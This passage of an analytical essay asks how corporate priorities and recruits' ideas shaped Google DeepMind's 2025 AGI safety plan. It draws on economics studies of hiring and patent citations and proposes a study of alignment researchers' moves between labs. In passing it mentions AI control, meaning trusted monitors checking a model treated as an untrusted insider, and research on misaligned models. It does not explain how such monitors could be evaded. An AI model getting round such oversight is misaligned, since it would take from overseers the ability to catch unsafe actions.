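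The introduction contains the passage that most resembles a corporate position. Shah and colleagues argue that premature regulation of a new technology can backfire, and cite airline deregulation as a case where looser rules brought economic benefits without making flying less safe. That argument benefits Google, which faced new AI laws in several places. The technical plan hardly depends on it, because they go on to say that waiting to observe harm is unacceptable when the harm could be severe. But plenty of economists with no stake in Google would make the same argument about regulation, so the passage raises the odds of corporate influence only modestly.

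Google's legal interests may also have affected how firmly the lab expressed its intentions. In their 2024 summary, Shah and colleagues accepted the criticism that the Frontier Safety Framework contained no commitments, and said that the science was too young for them. A lawyer trying to limit the company's liability would also have advised against commitments. Shah told Wiblin that opinion about training models on alignment research had reversed, and cited this as an argument against commitments. His example makes the scientific reason more credible but doesn't rule out the legal one.

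### Which events came early enough

In the section on assumptions, Shah and colleagues cite a forecast as it stood "at the time of writing in late October 2024", so they wrote part of the text more than five months before publication. The table compares the timing of the main company and regulatory events with that date. The dates of the merger, the Gemini release, the Seoul commitments, the revised principles and the EU code are general knowledge in the field.

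| Date | Event | Could it have shaped the April 2025 text? |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Google announces the merger of DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab | Yes, throughout |
| October 2023 | The lab describes its safety policies for the UK's AI Safety Summit | Yes |
| December 2023 | Google releases the first Gemini models | Yes, throughout |
| May 2024 | The lab publishes its safety framework; four days later Google and other companies make safety commitments at a summit in Seoul | Yes, especially the part on misuse |
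| February 2025 | Google revises its AI principles | Late changes only |
| July 2025 | The EU publishes its code of practice for general-purpose AI models | No, although drafts were public from November 2024 |

Some outside pressure came early enough that it could have influenced the 2025 approach. *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Google DeepMind)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, dates the lab's response to 27 October 2023. According to the entry's machine-generated summary, which nobody had yet reviewed, the lab described testing models for risks and having people try to break the models' safeguards. Both became part of the lab's 2025 approach to misuse.

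At the Seoul summit, companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Google's framework was already public, but the lab presumably knew what governments were about to ask for, so publishing first does not show that it acted without pressure. The promise did not require a long research programme on misalignment, so outside obligation explains the misuse half of the plan better than it explains debate, robust training or treating the model as an untrusted insider.

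In 2024 Shah and colleagues wrote that their framework had to cover many different uses of language models across Google, while rivals had a single chatbot and a service for developers. This affected whom they consulted and how they planned safeguards. They also said that their small team had led Google's strategy in this area, so the researchers influenced the company as well as being influenced by it.

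In February 2025, Google dropped from its AI principles a list of uses it had promised to avoid, including weapons. That decision doesn't seem to have shaped what "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" says about military AI. The paper names it as one of two settings where an AI's mistakes could most plausibly cause severe harm, because competition might push people to deploy it despite the risks. It adds that developers could keep AI out of situations with extreme stakes altogether. These passages may predate the February revision, but nobody removed them in the two months before publication.

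The final EU code came too late to influence the 2025 approach, but it may have influenced the safety framework. The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers must assess (general knowledge in the field), and Google DeepMind added the same risk to the version of its framework published two months later. The lab had tested models for persuasion in 2024 and listed it among the dangers of misuse in the 2025 approach, so the code may have raised the priority of an idea the lab already had.

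Timing is poor evidence for the corporate explanation because the events were so frequent. Shah and colleagues announced on 20 August 2024 that they were revising their approach, one day short of three months after the Seoul commitments. But slightly more than half of the days between the merger and the plan's publication fall within three months after one of the events in the table. Even if corporate influence made such a match certain, the likelihood ratio would be less than 2. The timing of hires is no better as evidence, because the team was growing so fast that almost any change would have followed somebody's arrival.

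The merger also blurs the difference between the two explanations, because it brought Google Brain's researchers into the same organisation as DeepMind's. If a former Brain researcher contributed an idea, it would have come from a new colleague, but one who was there only because of a corporate decision.

### The move towards Gemini

Events after the plan show Google's priorities more clearly. In July 2026, Shah and Farquhar wrote that the team had historically avoided working on Gemini's current priorities because such work took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. The team preferred more conceptual methods that might still work on superintelligent AI. It now has a Deep Alignment group, which looks for projects likely to remain useful for future systems and works with the Gemini teams to put them into production. One project investigated how different stages of Gemini's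 later training affect its safety.

Shah and Farquhar give three safety reasons for the change:

- Current models are probably similar enough to the systems that will speed up AI research for lessons from one to apply to the other.
- Choices made now may affect how easy later models are to align.
- If powerful AI comes soon, a Gemini model could itself be doing the research that produces its successors, so that model needs to be aligned.

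The corporate reading is that Gemini had become Google's most important AI product and the company wanted its safety researchers to help with it. Both readings predict closer work with the Gemini teams, and Shah and Farquhar had little reason to mention management pressure in a public summary.

By April 2025 the plan already included short timelines and the possibility of AI speeding up its own development, so these beliefs alone can't explain why the team changed course when it did. Models had since improved, which made them better stand-ins for future systems, and Google's need for help with Gemini had presumably grown. A dated proposal for the Deep Alignment group, along with the objections to it, would show which change mattered more.

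Some of the team's other work suggests that commercial priorities do not set its whole agenda. The team continues to develop the theory of debate, has proved that generally competent agents must learn a model of the world, and advised on more than 70 pieces of outside research in two years. None of this has an obvious use in the next Gemini release. The safety organisation also had a separate Gemini Safety team by 2024, so Google did not depend on the AGI researchers for ordinary product safety.

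Shah told Wiblin that DeepMind had paid for an AGI safety team since well before he joined, although it did not need one. This is some evidence that the company cares about more than immediate profit. But a respected safety team also helps a company recruit researchers and reassure governments, so the spending may not have been purely altruistic.

### Priorities as a filter

Corporate priorities need not supply any ideas to have a large effect on a plan. They can determine which ideas survive, whoever proposed them.

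Suppose, with invented numbers, that hires propose ten ideas and outsiders another ten, and that half of each group's ideas fit Google's products. The company adopts 80% of the ideas that fit and 10% of those that don't, which gives it eight that fit and one that doesn't. Almost 90% of the adopted ideas fit Google's products, although only half of the proposals did and none came from the company itself. Someone who saw only the final plan might conclude that corporate priorities had produced it.

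Shah's account of Gemini's many competing requirements suggests how Google's priorities affect which safety ideas it adopts. Changing the model's weights can interfere with any of those requirements. Filters outside the model are much easier to update, because engineers can target a particular problem without changing the weights. Google is therefore more likely to adopt an idea that can be added around a finished model than one that requires training the model differently.

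This helps to explain why Redwood's work on control did so well. Its trusted monitors can check a model's actions without changing the model, and Shah expects control to be the lab's main basis, in the medium term, for arguing that misalignment does not make Gemini unsafe to use internally. The adoption of control probably had three causes: the idea came from a nonprofit, its merits persuaded the head of the safety team, and the way Google builds its models made it relatively easy to adopt.

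An idea can also appear in the plan but stay out of the product because it would reduce performance or take too much work. Shah and colleagues rejected quantilizers because they would reduce performance too much, but kept MONA's short-sighted training, which might also reduce performance, because their own experiments supported it. Writing about a method takes much less work than rebuilding Gemini around it, so Google is probably more willing to include a method in the plan than in the product.

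People also learn what the company will accept. Shah advises outsiders who want a lab to adopt their ideas to specify exactly what it should do and why this won't harm its other priorities. Researchers inside the lab presumably learn the same lesson, and may stop proposing ideas that conflict with those priorities before anyone has to reject them. A hired critic who did this could appear to agree with the company.

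Measuring how much Google's priorities affected which safety proposals it adopted would require a record of the proposals it adopted and those it did not, including each one's expected cost and the evidence for it at the time. If those priorities mattered, Google should have adopted cheap proposals more often than expensive ones with equally good evidence. It should also have adopted expensive proposals when their cost fell, even if nobody new had arrived to argue for them.

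## What statistical studies of hiring show

Nobody outside Google can list the safety proposals it turned down, and a single plan can't show how often a lab uses its recruits' ideas. Economists have studied that question in other fields, where thousands of people change jobs and leave dated records. They use patents most often, because each one lists its inventors, owner and date, and the earlier patents it cites.

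### Following inventors to a new employer

Singh and Agrawal (2011), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, asked whether a firm uses an inventor's earlier patents more after hiring the inventor. They estimated that this use rises by about 219% on average, to a little over three times the previous rate. Their 2010 working paper of the same title, which explains the calculation in detail, put the rise at 202%, also roughly a tripling.

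Singh and Agrawal started with patents that inventors had applied for alone between 1981 and 1990. In 3,976 cases, the inventor later moved to another firm. They paired each of these patents with one from the same year and the same broad technology class, whose inventor worked at a different firm and did not move in the next 12 years. They then counted how often the firm that hired the mover cited each patent in a pair.

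| Citations from the hiring firm, per patent per year | Before the move | After the move | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits' patents | 0.0140 | 0.0396 | +0.0256 |
| Matched patents | 0.0051 | 0.0061 | +0.0010 |

Someone who looked only at the years after the move would conclude that hiring had multiplied citations by more than six. But the firm was already citing the recruits' patents almost three times as often as the matched ones before it hired anyone. Singh and Agrawal therefore subtracted the change in the matched patents from the change in the recruits' patents, a method called difference-in-differences:

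0.0256 − 0.0010 = 0.0246 extra citations per patent per year

The subtraction removes any fixed difference between the two sets, such as the recruits' patents being better, and any trend they share, such as the firm's growing interest in a technology. A fuller calculation, which allowed for each patent's starting level, its age and the calendar year, gave 0.0283, or 202% of the original 0.0140.

Even after an inventor moved, the hiring firm cited the inventor's average earlier patent only about once in 25 years. Most of a recruit's earlier inventions had no visible effect on the new employer, so it is not surprising that only one of Alexander Matt Turner's five earlier ideas clearly reached the 2025 approach.

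The averages also give a rough estimate of how often a firm's use of an idea depended on hiring its inventor. The extra 0.0246 citations are about 62% of the 0.0396 after the move, so if the comparison is fair, about 62% of those citations would not have happened without the move. This would be a useful starting probability for a case like the 2025 approach, but it includes recruits' citations of their own work.

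### When recruits use their own ideas

Singh and Agrawal separated the recruits' later patents from those of their new colleagues. In a more closely matched sample, the recruits accounted for 46% of the increase, colleagues who had already shared a patent with the recruit for 22%, and everyone else at the firm for 32%.

Singh and Agrawal expected the recruits' share of citations to their earlier patents to shrink quickly as colleagues learned the ideas, but it fell only slightly. Eight years after the recruits arrived, their share was still more than a third.

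Leaving out self-citations also lowers the estimated share of citations that depended on the hire. In the original sample, the hiring firm's other inventors made 0.0250 citations per patent per year after the move, of which 0.0100 were extra. The share was therefore about 40% for these colleagues' citations, compared with 62% for all citations.

Singh and Agrawal counted a new patent as the recruit's own use whenever the recruit was one of its inventors, even if colleagues did most of the work. By that rule, every citation in the 2025 plan to one of its authors' earlier papers is a self-citation, including those to all ten works from before the recruits joined the lab. Those citations can't show that anyone else at the lab learned from the recruits. Neel Nanda's earlier papers may be cited because his colleagues found them valuable, or because he wrote the passages that cite them.

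A recruit who writes an idea into a plan has still brought it into the document, and co-authors on a company paper can object to it, which users of a patent database can't do. But an idea that only the recruit uses may disappear when the recruit leaves. Singh and Agrawal point out that the employer's dependence on the recruit gives the recruit bargaining power.

Colleagues' work is better evidence that they learned a recruit's idea when the recruit took no part in it. Geoffrey Irving took no part in most of Google DeepMind's work on debate since he left, and he can't have written the plan's passages on debate as an employee citing himself.

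### Firms choose whom to hire

All these estimates can be biased by selection, the tendency of employers to hire people whose ideas they already like. This can happen in at least two ways. Good or relevant work may attract both citations and job offers, in which case the new firm would have used the recruit's ideas even without the hire. Or a firm's decision to enter a field may lead it both to hire an expert in that field and to start using the expert's ideas.

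Direct evidence shows that inventors who move differ from those who stay. *Markets for Inventors*, a study of which IBM inventors other firms hired away, found that the quality of an inventor's work was one driver of mobility.

Comparing the years before and after a move accounts for the first form of selection if the recruit's advantage stayed constant. Singh and Agrawal checked this by looking at the last two years before each move. Citations from the hiring firm had already begun to rise slightly, which suggested that the matched patents were not similar enough.

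They therefore built a second sample, matching patents on year and technology class and also on total citations before the move, citations from the hiring firm, the inventor's experience and the time the patent office took. The early rise disappeared, and the estimated effect was almost the same, at 0.0296 extra citations a year compared with 0.0283 in the first sample.

Singh and Agrawal's closer matching excluded 36% of the recruits' patents because they had no suitable match. The excluded patents had more citations before the move, and were probably the ideas the hiring firms wanted most. A well-known critic whose work a lab has been reading for years would be hard to match for the same reason.

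The second form of selection remains possible. Suppose a firm decides in January to work on a new technology, hires a specialist in March and starts citing the specialist's patents in June. The records would look the same whether or not the hire led to the citations. Singh and Agrawal acknowledge this, and prefer to say that hiring "facilitates" the use of ideas rather than causes it.

Something similar could easily have happened at Google DeepMind. By August 2024, the safety team was growing very quickly and planned to give robust training and monitoring a larger role. If it recruited people to carry out that plan, their earlier papers would match the new priorities even though the team had set those priorities before hiring them.

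### Which moves carry ideas

In *Learning-by-hiring* (2003), Song, Almeida and Wu asked when hiring is most likely to transfer knowledge. They studied the patents of engineers who had left American firms for firms in other countries. According to Singh and Agrawal, this work showed that recruits built on their former employers' ideas more often than colleagues who had never worked for those employers did.

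In one sample of engineers, hiring transferred more knowledge when the firm relied less on its own past work, when the recruit's expertise was very different from the firm's, and when the recruit worked outside the firm's main technologies.

If safety research follows the same pattern, a lab should learn most from people whose background is unlike its own. Turner objected to dividing alignment into outer and inner problems, but the lab had used a similar division since 2017 and kept it. Raluca Ada Popa brought expertise in computer security to a field dominated by machine learning. By these criteria she is a more likely source of new ideas than Turner, although the label "hired critic" fits her much less. This is only a reason to investigate her role, since nobody has said publicly what she contributed.

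Academic scientists may be a closer comparison than engineers, because they publish their ideas. *The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge across Time and Space* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat, 2012) followed 9,483 leading life scientists in the United States, of whom 2,894 moved to another academic institution at least 50 miles away.

Azoulay and colleagues paired articles that scientists had published before moving to a new institution with articles by scientists who stayed. The two articles in a pair came from the same journal and year and had similar citation histories. The researchers found matches for only about a quarter of the movers' articles, which left 10,249 pairs. They then counted citations from the areas around the mover's old and new institutions, excluding self-citations.

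After an author moved, the average article gained 0.069 more citations a year from the new area than the article it was paired with gained from a comparable distant place. Citations from the old area did not fall measurably. Colleagues seem to keep using an author's ideas after the author leaves, at least in academic science. This makes it more plausible that Irving and Jan Leike influenced a plan they did not sign.

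Patents followed a different pattern. After a scientist moved, citations to the scientist's patents from later patents in the area they had left fell by 0.121 a year. Most of those citations came from companies, which may need the inventor nearby to make use of an invention. But the decline seems to have begun almost four years before the move, so the scientist may have left because local firms were losing interest. Google DeepMind is a company whose researchers publish much as academics do, so it is hard to say which pattern applies.

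Selection is easier to see here than in Singh and Agrawal's closely matched sample. Citations from the new area started rising two years before the scientist arrived. By the year before the move, the movers' articles already had an average of 0.62 citations from the area they were about to join, while their partners had 0.36 from a distant place the researchers picked at random. As Azoulay and colleagues note, people who know a scientist's work are more likely to offer them a job. A random place is also a poor substitute for the place the staying scientist would have moved to, because people there may never have been interested in the scientist's work.

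Azoulay and colleagues excluded scientists who left universities for industry, the move most like a professor joining Google DeepMind. Economists studying AI professors who leave for companies have mostly asked what universities and their students lose (general knowledge in the field). That research doesn't establish whether the companies used the professors' earlier ideas.

### The comparison group can change the answer

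In 1993 Adam Jaffe, Manuel Trajtenberg and Rebecca Henderson reported that patents were especially likely to be cited by nearby inventors. Industries cluster in particular places, so some of this would happen even if nobody learned from their neighbours. To allow for that, the researchers compared the citing patents with others in the same technology class.

Peter Thompson and Melanie Fox-Kean objected in 2005 that these classes were too broad and often grouped patents from different industries. When they used a more detailed classification, the city and state effects disappeared and only the national effect remained, according to AcaWiki's summary, *Patent citations and the geography of knowledge spillovers*. A later study, *Localized Knowledge Spillovers*, also tried finer classes, and the main results held up.

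The same mistake would be easy to make with alignment researchers. A lab that is expanding its interpretability work will cite more interpretability papers whether or not it hires the people who wrote them. Comparing an interpretability researcher it hired with someone who works on debate would therefore make the hire seem to matter even if it made no difference. A fair comparison would be with another interpretability researcher, preferably one who worked on the same technique.

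Singh and Agrawal's closer matching only partly addresses this objection. They still used the broad technology classes, and they used the hiring firm's earlier citations to judge which patents were relevant to it. A firm that had cited neither patent before the move might still have been about to need one much more than the other.

Arora, Belenzon and Lee (2017), in *Reversed Citations and the Localization of Knowledge Spillovers*, examined citations that were unlikely to reflect knowledge passing from the older invention to the newer one. They concluded that knowledge may well spread locally, but that patent citations are unlikely to capture it. If they are right, a recruit's new colleagues might cite the recruit's patents mainly because they and the recruit now work on similar products. Surveys cited by Azoulay and colleagues suggest that roughly half of the citations between patents reflect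 some flow of knowledge.

The recruit may also influence the comparison group. In Singh and Agrawal's closely matched sample, the hiring firm's citations to the matched patents rose by 0.0092 a year after the move, and about two-fifths of that rise came from patents by the recruit. They speculate that a recruit can make the firm better at using ideas from the whole field. If so, subtracting the rise in citations to the matched patents removes part of the recruit's effect.

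Arthur Conmy or another recruit could have led Google DeepMind to rely on Redwood Research in this way. A difference-in-differences study that used Redwood's papers as the comparison would then subtract some of that recruit's influence from its estimate.

### A study of alignment researchers

Nobody needs access to confidential drafts to run a similar study on AI labs. It could work as follows:

1. List researchers who had published an alignment proposal before a cutoff date, without looking at which proposals the labs later used.
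2. Record which of them joined Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, and when.
3. Pair each recruit's proposal with one by somebody whom none of the three labs hired. Match on the specific topic, the year, total citations and citations from the hiring lab before the move.
4. Have readers who do not know who was hired record each lab's use of each proposal, year by year, in its papers and plans.
5. Compare the changes before and after the move, first for all the lab's documents and then only for those the recruit did not co-write.

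Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab used the recruits' proposals 0.2 times a year before hiring them and 0.6 times a year afterwards, while its use of the matched proposals rose from 0.2 to 0.4. Hiring would then account for 0.2 extra uses a year, half of the recruits' 0.4 rise. If leaving out documents the recruits co-wrote reduced the extra use to 0.05, most of the effect would come from recruits using their own ideas.

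Comparing the three labs provides a further check. If hiring spreads ideas, then after Anthropic hires someone who wrote a proposal, its use of that proposal should rise more than Google DeepMind's. The proposal's quality and general popularity could not explain the difference, because both labs would be responding to the same idea. Anthropic might already have had a particular interest in the topic, so the check should also compare the labs in the years before the hire.

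Missing joining dates can be estimated. Singh and Agrawal, who also lacked exact dates for their inventors' moves, estimated them from the last patent at the old firm and the first at the new one. They dropped the roughly 30% of moves where the gap was longer than four years. Machine-learning researchers publish more often than most inventors apply for patents, and their papers usually state where they work, so the same method might date Turner's and Scott Emmons's arrivals to within a year.

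The sample would be very small. No public list of such hires exists, but 100 across the three labs is probably a generous guess. If the study matched the same share of hires as Singh and Agrawal did in their closer sample, it would keep 64 of the 100. At the rate Azoulay and colleagues achieved, it would keep about 26.

That is probably too few. If the labs adopted 20% of the outsiders' proposals and 40% of the recruits', which would be a large effect, a simple comparison would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold. With 30 in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −3 to 43 percentage points, so the result would be consistent with no effect.

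Counting several proposals from each person would add less information than it seems, because a lab that likes one of a person's proposals will probably like the others. Researchers from the same group, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI, are not fully independent either. A study of Google DeepMind alone would have too small a sample, since the 2025 approach has only thirty authors and several of them had no earlier work on alignment.

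A larger sample would not remove selection bias. Singh and Agrawal recommend looking for moves that the new employer's plans did not cause, such as those caused by an office closing. OpenAI's decision to break up its Superalignment team in May 2024 (general knowledge in the field) comes close, because it gave several researchers a reason to leave at the same time. But there were only a handful of these researchers, and other labs still chose which of them to hire.

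### How far patents resemble a research plan

A company usually applies for a patent on something it has made and may want to sell, but a research plan can mention an idea in one sentence without anyone at the company working on it. Including a recruit's idea in the plan could therefore take almost no effort, which should make hiring look more effective in plans than in patents. Patent citations, like the plan's own references, are also weak evidence of priorities.

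The studies also mainly count ideas from before the move. The proposed study would therefore leave out Turner's argument about self-fulfilling misalignment, the idea of his that most clearly entered the plan. Including his later work would create a different problem, because nobody can tell what he would have written elsewhere.

Being able to read a paper is evidently not the same as noticing it or knowing how to use it. This weakens the most obvious objection to the analogy, which is that alignment researchers publish openly, so a lab can read their ideas without hiring them. Granted patents are public too, yet hiring firms cited recruits' patents about three times as often after the move. Azoulay and colleagues found that the gain at the new location was more than three times as large for articles from 1995 onwards as for older ones, although the internet had made it easier to read work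 from anywhere. They advise caution, since other things changed over the same period.

Alignment differs from ordinary industry in how much its researchers already read one another's work. An ordinary firm almost never cites a given outside patent, so the rate at which it does can triple and still be tiny. Google DeepMind's plan cites dozens of works by alignment researchers whom the lab apparently never employed, including many of the field's best-known proposals. If a lab already has a 50% chance of using a prominent idea, hiring its author can at most double that chance. Hiring could matter more for an obscure idea, or for one that takes months of unpublished trial and error to get working.
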